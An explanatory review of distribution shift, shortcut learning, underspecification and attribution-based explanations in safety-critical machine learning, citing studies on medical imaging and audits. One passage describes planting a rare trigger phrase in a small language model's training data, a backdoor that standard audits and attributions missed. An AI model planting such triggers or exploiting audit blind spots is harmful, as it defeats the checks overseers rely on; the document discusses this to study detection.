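# Explainability and robustness under distribution shift in safety-critical AI systems

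## What are distribution shift and explainability, and what makes a system safety-critical?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a car maker might train a pedestrian detector on footage from sunny cities and then sell the car in Norway. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a model produced a given output. Both subjects apply outside safety engineering, but they matter most where a wrong output can injure somebody, as in driverless cars, software that reads medical scans, and malware detectors.

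These systems contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. No one specified what it should do on a foggy night or with an unfamiliar scanner. Engineers can test it in conditions they anticipate, such as fog. They can also work out which features of the input it depends on and check whether fog hides them, which requires a correct explanation of its behaviour. They hope to find *robustness*, which means that performance stays acceptable when conditions change.

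### Safety-critical systems

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee's report, defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment. The committee treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below a level that society will tolerate. That level varies with the setting, so the same aircraft may face different standards in commercial and military service. Engineers often express the target as a "safety integrity level" from 1 to 4. Traffic lights at a junction might need level 1, while a fly-by-wire flight control system needs level 4. Conventional engineering has set a high standard. On the figures the committee cites for commercial jets in 2022, a person could fly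 every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

The committee's list of safety-critical applications includes collision avoidance in cars and diagnostic imaging. When the learned component in a car misses a pedestrian, the harm comes quickly, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. A missed tumour harms one patient over months, and in that time the same model may repeat the error on every similar patient.

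Whether security systems are safety-critical is debatable. A malware detector on a hospital network can miss a program that locks patient records within minutes, or one that stays dormant for months, and the people harmed may never have used a computer. Yet a recital of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure. The National Academies' definition is wider. It is based on the harm a failure can cause, and seems to cover a detector whose failure can disable an intensive care unit's equipment.

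Engineers usually argue for a system's safety in a *safety case*, a body of evidence that the safeguards will work in the conditions they expect. The National Academies point out that this argument holds only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. For a learned component, a dataset largely defines those environments. The component can also fail without any malfunction. For example, a model may misread a road sign half covered by snow even though its hardware and code worked as specified. ISO 21448, a separate international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards, in which a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

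### How the data can change

Write *x* for an input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the correct answer, such as "pedestrian". The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of meeting each input together with each answer. It factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given that input. In the other factorisation, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x|y) is the probability of each input given that answer. Any change in P(x,y) is a distribution shift. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, use these factorisations to give the standard definitions of two special cases.

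In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a car that moves from a dry region to a wet one meets more rain at night, but the correct label for a person in the road doesn't change. The model can still make more errors, because it only approximates P(y|x), and it usually does so best where it had plenty of training data. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images. Its overall error is 1.9% with nine daytime images for every night image, and 5.5% with equal numbers, even though its error rate on each type of image is the same.

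In *label shift*, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, influenza is more common in January than in October, but patients who have it look much the same.

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between an input and its correct answer. If a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, some readings that counted as normal last year count as disease this year. A model trained on last year's labels will get those readings wrong, however well it learned the labels. Label shift also changes P(y|x), the probability of an answer given the input. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of influenza in January than in October because influenza is more common in January. That change comes entirely from the new mix of cases, whereas in the blood-pressure example the correct answer for the same input changes.

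The distinction matters because different kinds of shift need different repairs. Someone who knows the new frequency of a disease can correct a model's probabilities for label shift with simple arithmetic. After concept drift, that correction doesn't help, and the developers need new labels or a new rule. Real shifts often combine several kinds. A hospital that buys a new scanner and takes in patients from another district changes both how disease looks in its images and how common it is among its patients. Kulinski and Inouye study changes in the joint distribution as a whole and leave the special cases to future work.

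A shift is a property of a population of inputs, while an *out-of-distribution input* is a single input unlike anything in the training data, such as a horse-drawn carriage on a motorway. Either can occur without the other. One carriage hardly changes the statistics of traffic, and a disease can become ten times rarer while every patient still resembles those in the training data.

These definitions do not depend on why the data changed, but the cause matters a lot for safety. Natural changes, such as weather, ageing sensors and new patient populations, can be severe, but they do not get worse because a particular model handles them badly. An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the model gets wrong. If a malware detector misses one malicious program in a thousand on a random sample, it should miss about the same proportion of another random sample from the same source. But an attacker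 who finds one program that gets through can send it to every target. Average performance on past data therefore helps predict performance under natural conditions, provided they stay similar, but is much less useful for predicting performance against an attacker.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction in *Article 15* (European Commission edition). Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through *data poisoning* (manipulating the training set) and *adversarial examples* (inputs designed to make the trained model err).

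### One test, two populations

Label shift can do serious damage while leaving a model's headline figures intact. Take a diagnostic model with 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% *specificity* (it clears 90% of people who do not). A specialist clinic uses it on patients of whom 20% are ill. A screening programme then uses the same model on the general public, of whom 2% are ill. For every 1,000 people:

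| | Clinic (20% ill) | Screening (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Ill people the model flags | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people the model flags | 80 | 98 |
| All people the model flags | 260 | 116 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 69% | 16% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*, the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease. It is 180/260 in the clinic and 18/116 in the screening programme. A doctor who learned in the clinic to treat a positive result as probably right would be wrong about five times in six in the screening programme. This is because 980 of every thousand people screened are healthy, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of them. Those 98 false positives far outnumber the 18 ill people it correctly flags.

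Bayes' rule gives the same result in one step. The model flags ill people nine times as often as healthy ones (90% against 10%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. In the screening programme, they rise from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49, a probability of 16%. The same calculation corrects for label shift, and the only new information it requires is the new prevalence.

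Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would see no change. Negative results are more reliable in the screening programme, where about 1 in 440 people the model clears is ill, compared with about 1 in 37 in the clinic. The example assumes that disease looks the same in both settings. That is a strong assumption, because screening tends to catch disease earlier and in milder forms. If milder disease is harder to detect, sensitivity will fall as well.

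Now suppose the software prints "69% likely to be ill" beside every positive result. That figure is correct in the clinic but far too high in the screening programme, where the model is no longer *calibrated*. A model is calibrated when, among all cases to which it assigns probability *p*, a fraction *p* turn out to be positive. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* lists among the field's main metrics. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bands by stated probability, find the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases.

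Calibration depends on both the model and the population, so a model that is calibrated at one hospital may not be at another. Calibration alone is also not enough to make a model useful. If 20% of a clinic's patients have the predicted outcome, a program that printed "20%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help doctors identify who is at higher risk.

### Interpretable models and added explanations

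Some models are *interpretable by construction*. A short decision tree or a list of if-then rules can be its own explanation, because a person can follow the steps from input to output. Kshirsagar also includes systems that reason from stored cases, and neural networks whose output can only rise (or only fall) as a given input rises. According to Kshirsagar, these models lose some expressive power, meaning they cannot represent every pattern a large network can. A rule list can still contain a foolish rule, but a reader has a chance of spotting it.

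Nobody can follow the steps by which most deep neural networks reach an output, so people add *post-hoc* explanations after training. An *attribution* gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output, often as a heat map over an image. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are well-known methods that estimate these shares in different ways. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance "with a blood pressure ten points lower, the model would have put this patient at low risk". *Concept-based* explanations relate a network's internal activity to ideas that people already use, such as "irregular border" for a skin lesion, so that a specialist can check the model in familiar terms. *Written reasoning* is text, usually from a language model, that presents the steps towards an answer. When one model writes the justification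 for another system's decision, there is no particular reason to expect the text to match how that system reached it.

That worry applies in some degree to every post-hoc method. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what the model actually used, and *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to a person who knows the subject. For example, a model might detect lung disease partly from the typeface of a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of each image. The typeface is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. A heat map that highlighted only the lungs would seem plausible to most radiologists but would be unfaithful. One that also highlighted the corner would seem implausible, but it would be much more useful because it would show the hospital that the model may fail on images from other scanners.

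Expert approval can show that an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as blanking out a corner of an image to see whether the output changes. Kshirsagar recommends auditing the two properties separately and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can reassure a clinician while hiding a shortcut.

Explanations can describe a distribution shift as well as a model. Kulinski and Inouye observe that most research stops at detecting a shift and leaves a human operator to work out what it means. In their example, a fall in monthly sales could reflect a temporary supply problem or a lasting change in what customers want. They describe a shift with a map from the old data to the new, restricted to forms a person can read, such as a map that changes only a few features. If five sensors out of a hundred have begun to give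 higher readings, such a map can show which five. It does not show whether a model relied on those sensors, so an operator would still want a faithful explanation of the model.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, under Article 15, and transparent, under *Article 13* (European Commission edition). Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the expected level of robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Most of the Act's duties do not apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which covers cars, civil aviation and now machinery. The EU regulates these products mainly through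 sector-specific laws.

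## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail in new conditions?

Before releasing a model, developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and score the model on the part they set aside. This *held-out test* catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples come from the same places, machines and people as the training examples, so a cue that works in one set also works in the other. Two models can rely on different cues and get the same score, and developers may not notice the difference until conditions change.

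### Two cues, one score

Suppose hospital A wants a model to detect a disease from scans, and half the patients it scans are ill. The presence or absence of a visible lesion matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. So does that of a small mark that one scanner prints in the corner of its images, because staff tend to send the sickest patients to that machine. A model that relies only on the lesion and one that relies only on the mark both score 90% on held-out images from hospital A. Hospital B sees the same disease in the same proportion of patients, but its staff assign scanners at random, so the mark is unrelated to who is ill. The lesion model still scores 90% there, but the mark model falls to 50%.

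If the two cues go wrong independently of each other, 1,000 images from each hospital break down like this:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to the right answer | 810 | 450 |
| Only the lesion does | 90 | 450 |
| Only the mark does | 90 | 50 |
| Neither does | 10 | 50 |
| Lesion model correct | 900 | 900 |
| Mark model correct | 900 | 500 |

The two models disagree on 180 of hospital A's images, so a developer who happened to train both would see that they work differently. But each model is right on 90 of those images, so the developer could not use the scores to choose between them. Testing on 100,000 images from hospital A would not help, because it would only show more precisely that both models score 90% there.

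A real network can also combine the cues. When lesion and mark agree at hospital A, they are right in 810 cases out of 820, so a model that uses both can give their shared answer a probability of almost 99%. When they disagree, it can do no better than chance. Its accuracy is again 90% at hospital A, but about 70% at hospital B. Most training methods reward the more informative probabilities it gives at hospital A, so training on that hospital's data tends to favour a model that uses the mark at least a little.

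A model can pass its tests by learning a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data but fails under new conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. The rules that fit both the training data and the held-out test data include the one the developers intended and any number of shortcuts. Developers can tell them apart only with data that differ systematically from the training set. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

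Many shortcuts come from real patterns, so collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes them. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model can label most photographs of cows correctly by detecting grass. Chest X-ray models have learned to detect marks that identify the hospital, like the mark in the example above.

### Models that tie on the usual test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same expected error on data like the training data. If some of those models would keep working when conditions change and others would fail, which kind the developer gets is more or less a matter of chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* showed that this problem is common in practice.

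They distinguish underspecification from cases where the best-scoring model has to use the wrong cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous. That judgement may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignores the ink will score worse on the held-out test. Every well-trained model should then show much the same fault, whereas models trained identically under an underspecified procedure can have different faults.

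A model can fail in new conditions even when its form is right. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infectious person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. Suppose that rate is 0.1 a day, so cases double about every seven days. People might be infectious for ten days and infect 0.2 others a day, or for two days and infect 0.6 a day. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first and about 1.5% in the second.

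For neural networks, the researchers trained the same design many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the models performed equally well on the held-out test, then compared them on *stress tests*, sets of inputs chosen to check a particular requirement. The models included 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

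| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For underspecification, the spread in accuracy between copies of a model matters more than the fall in average accuracy. On pixelated images, ResNet-50's accuracy varied about twenty times as much between copies as it did on ordinary images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict its accuracy on the corrupted images. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because models that make more errors have more ways to disagree. But accuracy on ObjectNet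 also varied more between copies than random errors would explain, which suggests that some copies were better suited to it.

The medical results are closer to the two-hospital example. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on a camera type absent from the training data. Two copies produced about equally accurate probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but the accuracy of their probabilities differed markedly on the new one. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker because sampling noise could explain most of the variation between copies in accuracy on some skin types.

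Researchers studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The time of a blood test partly reflects staffing and ward rounds, which differ between hospitals. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different versions of the model. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, these changes mostly altered decisions about different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test, so the model apparently hadn't needed that cue.

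Simple models can have the same problem. The researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different members from groups of variants that people tend to inherit together. The scores performed similarly on British participants, and their ranking there only weakly predicted their ranking on participants the study classed as non-British (rank correlation 0.135).

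A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. Retraining with the same code and data may produce a model that behaves differently, so a safety engineer should run the stress tests again after retraining. Comparisons between designs should also account for this variation. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between random seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another.

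The ordinary test is still useful. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) acknowledges that language models that do better on familiar data are also likely to do better on unfamiliar data. This is compatible with the ResNet-50 results, because an ordinary score can help separate a poor model from a good one but is little help in choosing among fifty models that score within a fraction of a point of each other. The relation can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment in which the training images carried a misleading colour cue. When few training labels were wrong, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better after the cue weakened, but when many were wrong, they did worse.

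### The separation theorem

The copies in these experiments had similar scores but often gave different answers. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, preprint, August 2026) considers the more extreme case of two models that give identical answers on every test input.

Their proof works by construction. Take a reliable model that computes a score s(x) and predicts "ill" when the score is above zero. Now give the input one extra number, *v*, that equals zero in every case the test can contain. It might be a sensor channel that is active only in an emergency. The reliable model ignores *v*. A second model copies the first and adds a weight W on the extra number:

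s′(x) = s(x) + W·v

During testing *v* is zero, so W·v is zero and the two scores are equal for every input. The models therefore have the same accuracy, the same calibration, and the same value for any other statistic that depends only on the test inputs, the correct answers and the models' outputs. A detector that uses only this information will flag the faulty model and the reliable one equally often.

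When conditions change, *v* equals 1 for some inputs. The faulty model's scores for those inputs rise by W, while the reliable model's scores stay the same. If W is 8, a healthy patient whose score was −2, or a 12% probability of disease on the usual logistic scale, now gets a score of 6 from the faulty model, or 99.8%. If enough inputs change, the faulty model's accuracy can fall well below the reliable model's. In the researchers' synthetic check, which used a weight of 8, the two models made identical predictions in testing, but after the shift the reliable model was right 82% of the time and the faulty model 41%.

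The theorem proves that such a pair exists but not that such pairs are common, and the researchers say they are not claiming that deployed models typically contain such an input. There is some reason to think that ordinary training would seldom produce such a large weight. If *v* is also zero throughout the training data, its weight has no effect on the error, so training to reduce the error would not increase the weight from its starting value, which is usually small. A weight of 8 would more likely come from an attacker who planted it, or from training data that, unlike the test data, included cases where *v* was active.

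An input that is always exactly zero is also an idealisation, but Shakhovska and colleagues prove a second version of the result for inputs that vary slightly. The two models' weights still differ, but their test statistics become more similar the closer *v* stays to zero in testing, so a rare cue can be nearly as hard to find as an absent one.

### Does detection need access to the model's internals?

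The researchers conclude that detecting this failure "provably requires" reading the model's structure, such as its weights or gradients (how strongly the output responds to each input). They add that, under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify a closed model against this kind of failure before deployment. The conclusion follows from their definitions, which limit the tester to inputs from the test distribution.

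But a tester can get around that limit even with a closed model. She can take an ordinary input, change *v* from 0 to 1, and compare the outputs. If the model reports its scores, the reliable version's score won't change and the faulty version's will rise by exactly W, the same number an auditor would read from the weights. If the model reports only "ill" or "healthy", she may need to try several inputs, but a weight of 8 should soon flip one of them. The researchers exempt monitors that see shifted inputs after deployment, and the same exemption should cover a tester who makes up shifted inputs beforehand.

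Testers have difficulty knowing which changes to try. If 1,000 on-off inputs never vary in testing, a tester can check each one separately. But if the fault appears only when three of them change together, there are about 166 million combinations to search, and a photograph has far more. Reading the weights of a linear model avoids this search, because a weight of 8 is visible even if nobody thought about that input.

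Black-box testing can work well when the tester knows what to try, as recent work on medical images shows. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a patient's X-ray as another make of scanner would have produced it. They ran pneumonia classifiers on the redrawn images and compared the change in performance with the change on real images from that scanner. The correlation between the two was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations they tried, a change in sharpness.

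The 0.93 correlation may be inflated because the comparison covered only two scanner changes, one that mostly hurt performance and one that improved it. A method could correlate quite well just by getting those directions right. On rank agreement, a stricter test, the redrawn images scored 0.49 and the sharpness change 0.13. In mammography, estimates from the redrawn images usually had the right direction but were too small for some of the drops. The generator was also trained on images from the target scanner, so the method requires knowing in advance which scanner to prepare for.

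Even an audit with access to a model's internals can miss a flaw if its inputs don't trigger it. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model on messages after adding a rare phrase to a fifth of those in one class. Standard checks on clean messages, which didn't contain the phrase, looked normal. When the researchers added the phrase to messages from the other class, the model misclassified 99% of them, compared with 39% for a model trained without the phrase. The researchers had full access to the model, but their attributions also missed the phrase because they computed them on clean messages, and attributions only score text that is in the input.

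In a similar experiment with a linear model, the attributions did drift as the model came to rely on the planted cue, from 0.10 to 0.18 on the researchers' scale. But their limit for an acceptable explanation is 0.20, so the compromised model would still have passed. Their measure also compares a model's attributions with those of a trusted reference. An auditor without one has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether a cue is legitimate.

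According to the National Academies committee, developers can design training data to break the misleading correlations they anticipate, but practical ways to prevent or detect those they don't anticipate are still a research gap. The committee compares explanations to debugging tools, which can help people find such correlations but take a lot of labour.

Evidence that a model will cope with new conditions therefore has to come from its mechanism, from data that differ from the training conditions, or from both. Using both helps because each can guide the other. At hospital A, an attribution that highlights the corner of a scan would give the developer a reason to first test whether the model relies on the mark. Another thousand ordinary scans from hospital A would not reveal which cue the model uses. Whether people actually find shortcuts from attributions is a separate question.

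## Can explanations expose the cues that will fail?

An attribution can expose the scanner's mark at hospital A only if the method attributes the right share of the prediction to the mark, and a person looking at a suitable image realises that the mark has nothing to do with the disease. In experiments with planted shortcuts, the methods usually highlighted the cue when it was visible, but people often failed to recognise it as a shortcut.

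### How attributions divide the credit

Suppose a patient's scan shows a lesion and the scanner's mark, and the model outputs a 0.9 probability of disease. When the developer edits the image, the model outputs 0.1 with neither cue, 0.5 with only the lesion and 0.7 with only the mark. Together the cues raise the output by 0.8, and an attribution method has to divide that rise between them.

The rise is hard to divide between the two cues because each cue's effect depends on whether the other is present. The lesion raises the model's output by 0.4 in an image without the mark but by only 0.2 in an image with it. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, average each cue's effect over the possible orders of adding the cues. If the lesion comes first, it adds 0.4 and the mark then adds 0.4. If the mark comes first, it adds 0.6 and the lesion then adds 0.2. The lesion's average is therefore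 0.3 and the mark's is 0.5, which sum to the 0.8 rise.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, which gives the calculation above.

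The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature, so 20 features produce about a million sets. SHAP therefore approximates Shapley values rather than computing them from every set. Someone also has to choose what replaces an absent feature. If a grey patch covers the lesion in a scan, the altered scan may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's output for it is poor evidence of how the model treats lesions.

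LIME fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. For an image, it hides different parts, records the outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. If the four outputs in the example count equally, this fit also gives the lesion 0.3 and the mark 0.5. LIME normally gives more weight to versions that resemble the original image, which here would lower both shares, so the result depends on the user's settings.

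Gradient methods don't require hiding any part of the image. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes slightly, and a gradient map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. In the example, let a and b be the strengths of the lesion and the mark, each from 0 to 1, and suppose the output is 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.6b − 0.2ab, which reproduces the four outputs. With both cues at full strength, the gradient is 0.2 for the lesion and 0.4 for the mark. These sum to 0.6, less than the 0.8 that the two cues together add to the output, because a gradient describes only what happens close to the actual image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

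*Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline x̄, often an all-black image, and changes it gradually into the actual image x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in the feature:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, as both cues strengthen together, the lesion's gradient falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the mark's from 0.6 to 0.4. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values, although the two methods can disagree on other models. The baseline can matter a lot. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if the model depends on that area being dark.

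All four methods would show the developer that this model relies more on the mark than on the lesion, but they explain only one image at a time. Suppose the next patient has the same lesion but no mark on her scan. The model outputs 0.5, the lesion receives an attribution of 0.4, and the mark receives nothing because it isn't there. Her attribution looks reassuring even though the model has the same fault.

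### A shortcut planted in the background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built a model with a known shortcut to check whether attributions would reveal it. They placed every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. When they showed it only the backgrounds, it predicted the matching animal 97% of the time.

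They then ran 15 attribution methods on the model and compared the maps with two ideal ones, using a measure of visual similarity that gives 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. The first ideal map assigned all the credit to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.08. The second ideal map also accounted for how each method scored the background without an animal, and every method reached at least 0.78. The second comparison is an easier standard, since one of the two methods that scored below 0.08 on the first got the highest score on the second, 0.98. Still, most of the maps put a lot of weight on the background.

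The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
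|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortcut in the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because they saw it misname dogs. A shortcut model often makes no such visible errors until conditions change. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task where they have no expertise.

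### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In that experiment the researchers knew which cue they had planted when they judged the maps, but a developer usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case with models that estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identify dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

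The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, with the same measure of visual similarity. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
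| Faulty model's map of an untagged image, against the sound model's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that a developer who examines tagged images has a fair chance of seeing the problem. The third row weakens that result, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. A bright patch over the tag is therefore only a reason to test whether removing the tag changes the model's answer.

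The second row covers a developer who sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. By their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the methods produced noticeably different maps for the two models. But a developer with one model has nothing to compare its maps with, and a strange-looking map of an untagged hand would not point to a tag. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods did poorly even on images that contained the blur.

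The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. The user collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. It then measures how much a class score rises as the activity moves in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the faulty model's scores from the sound model's. Influence functions, another method, rank training images by their effect on a given prediction. They brought up tagged training images when the researchers started from a tagged image, but somebody again has to pick the right image to start from.

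In a second user study, 200 people rated models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told a random half of the participants about possible shortcuts and left the others to find them. The participants seem to have judged only dog-breed models, so the result may not carry over to X-rays. These are the median ratings of the faulty model:

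| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and those who used influence functions also gave the sound model a 3. Only people who knew about the shortcut and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV may have helped because it attaches a score to a named cue, whereas viewers of a heat map have to work out what the bright area means.

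### Later studies with users

People with machine learning experience also struggled in a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023). In one task, participants had to decide which of two models would classify an image correctly. One model detected trains and buses, and the other had learned to detect cars from bad labels. In the second task, they had to predict whether a model would change its answer after part of the image became blurred, as it might with a worn camera. Safety engineers need to make similar predictions before conditions change.

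Without explanations, participants were right 68% of the time in the first task and 57% in the second. People who saw SmoothGrad maps both while learning and while answering scored 49% and 63%. Those who saw artificial maps, which followed simple rules and nearly gave away the answer, scored 76% and 68%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The margins of error were around ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

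Participants' written descriptions suggest one way that maps can make a model's behavior harder to understand. In the blurring task, the model's prediction never changed for an image in which it had found no train or bus. 83% of people without maps noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those with real attribution maps. People who had a map for every image tended to interpret each one separately, which Im and colleagues suggest may have distracted them from the simpler pattern.

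Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Maps sometimes helped, but studies quite often found harm or no effect. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference. In tasks about the model itself, such as predicting its answers, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 online participants, in which maps that carried no information about the classifier made people worse at predicting its decisions than they were with no maps.

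Some studies measure only what people think of an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated how sufficient and trustworthy attribution maps seemed. Such ratings can't show whether the students would have found a shortcut. Müller also notes that maps often increase people's trust in a model without helping them perform better.

### Searching for suspects automatically

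If people need to suspect a cue before they can confirm it, software that suggests cues to check could help. Spectral Relevance Analysis computes attribution maps for many images and groups similar maps together. If the maps for one animal class form two clusters, one centred on the animal and the other on a corner of the photograph, a person can inspect the second. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that the method struggled when features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Both conditions are likely in medicine, where data are scarce.

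*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar idea to sound. The method extracts the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to find recurring themes for a person to check. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) goes further by having a language model propose possible biases in an image classifier and write code to test them.

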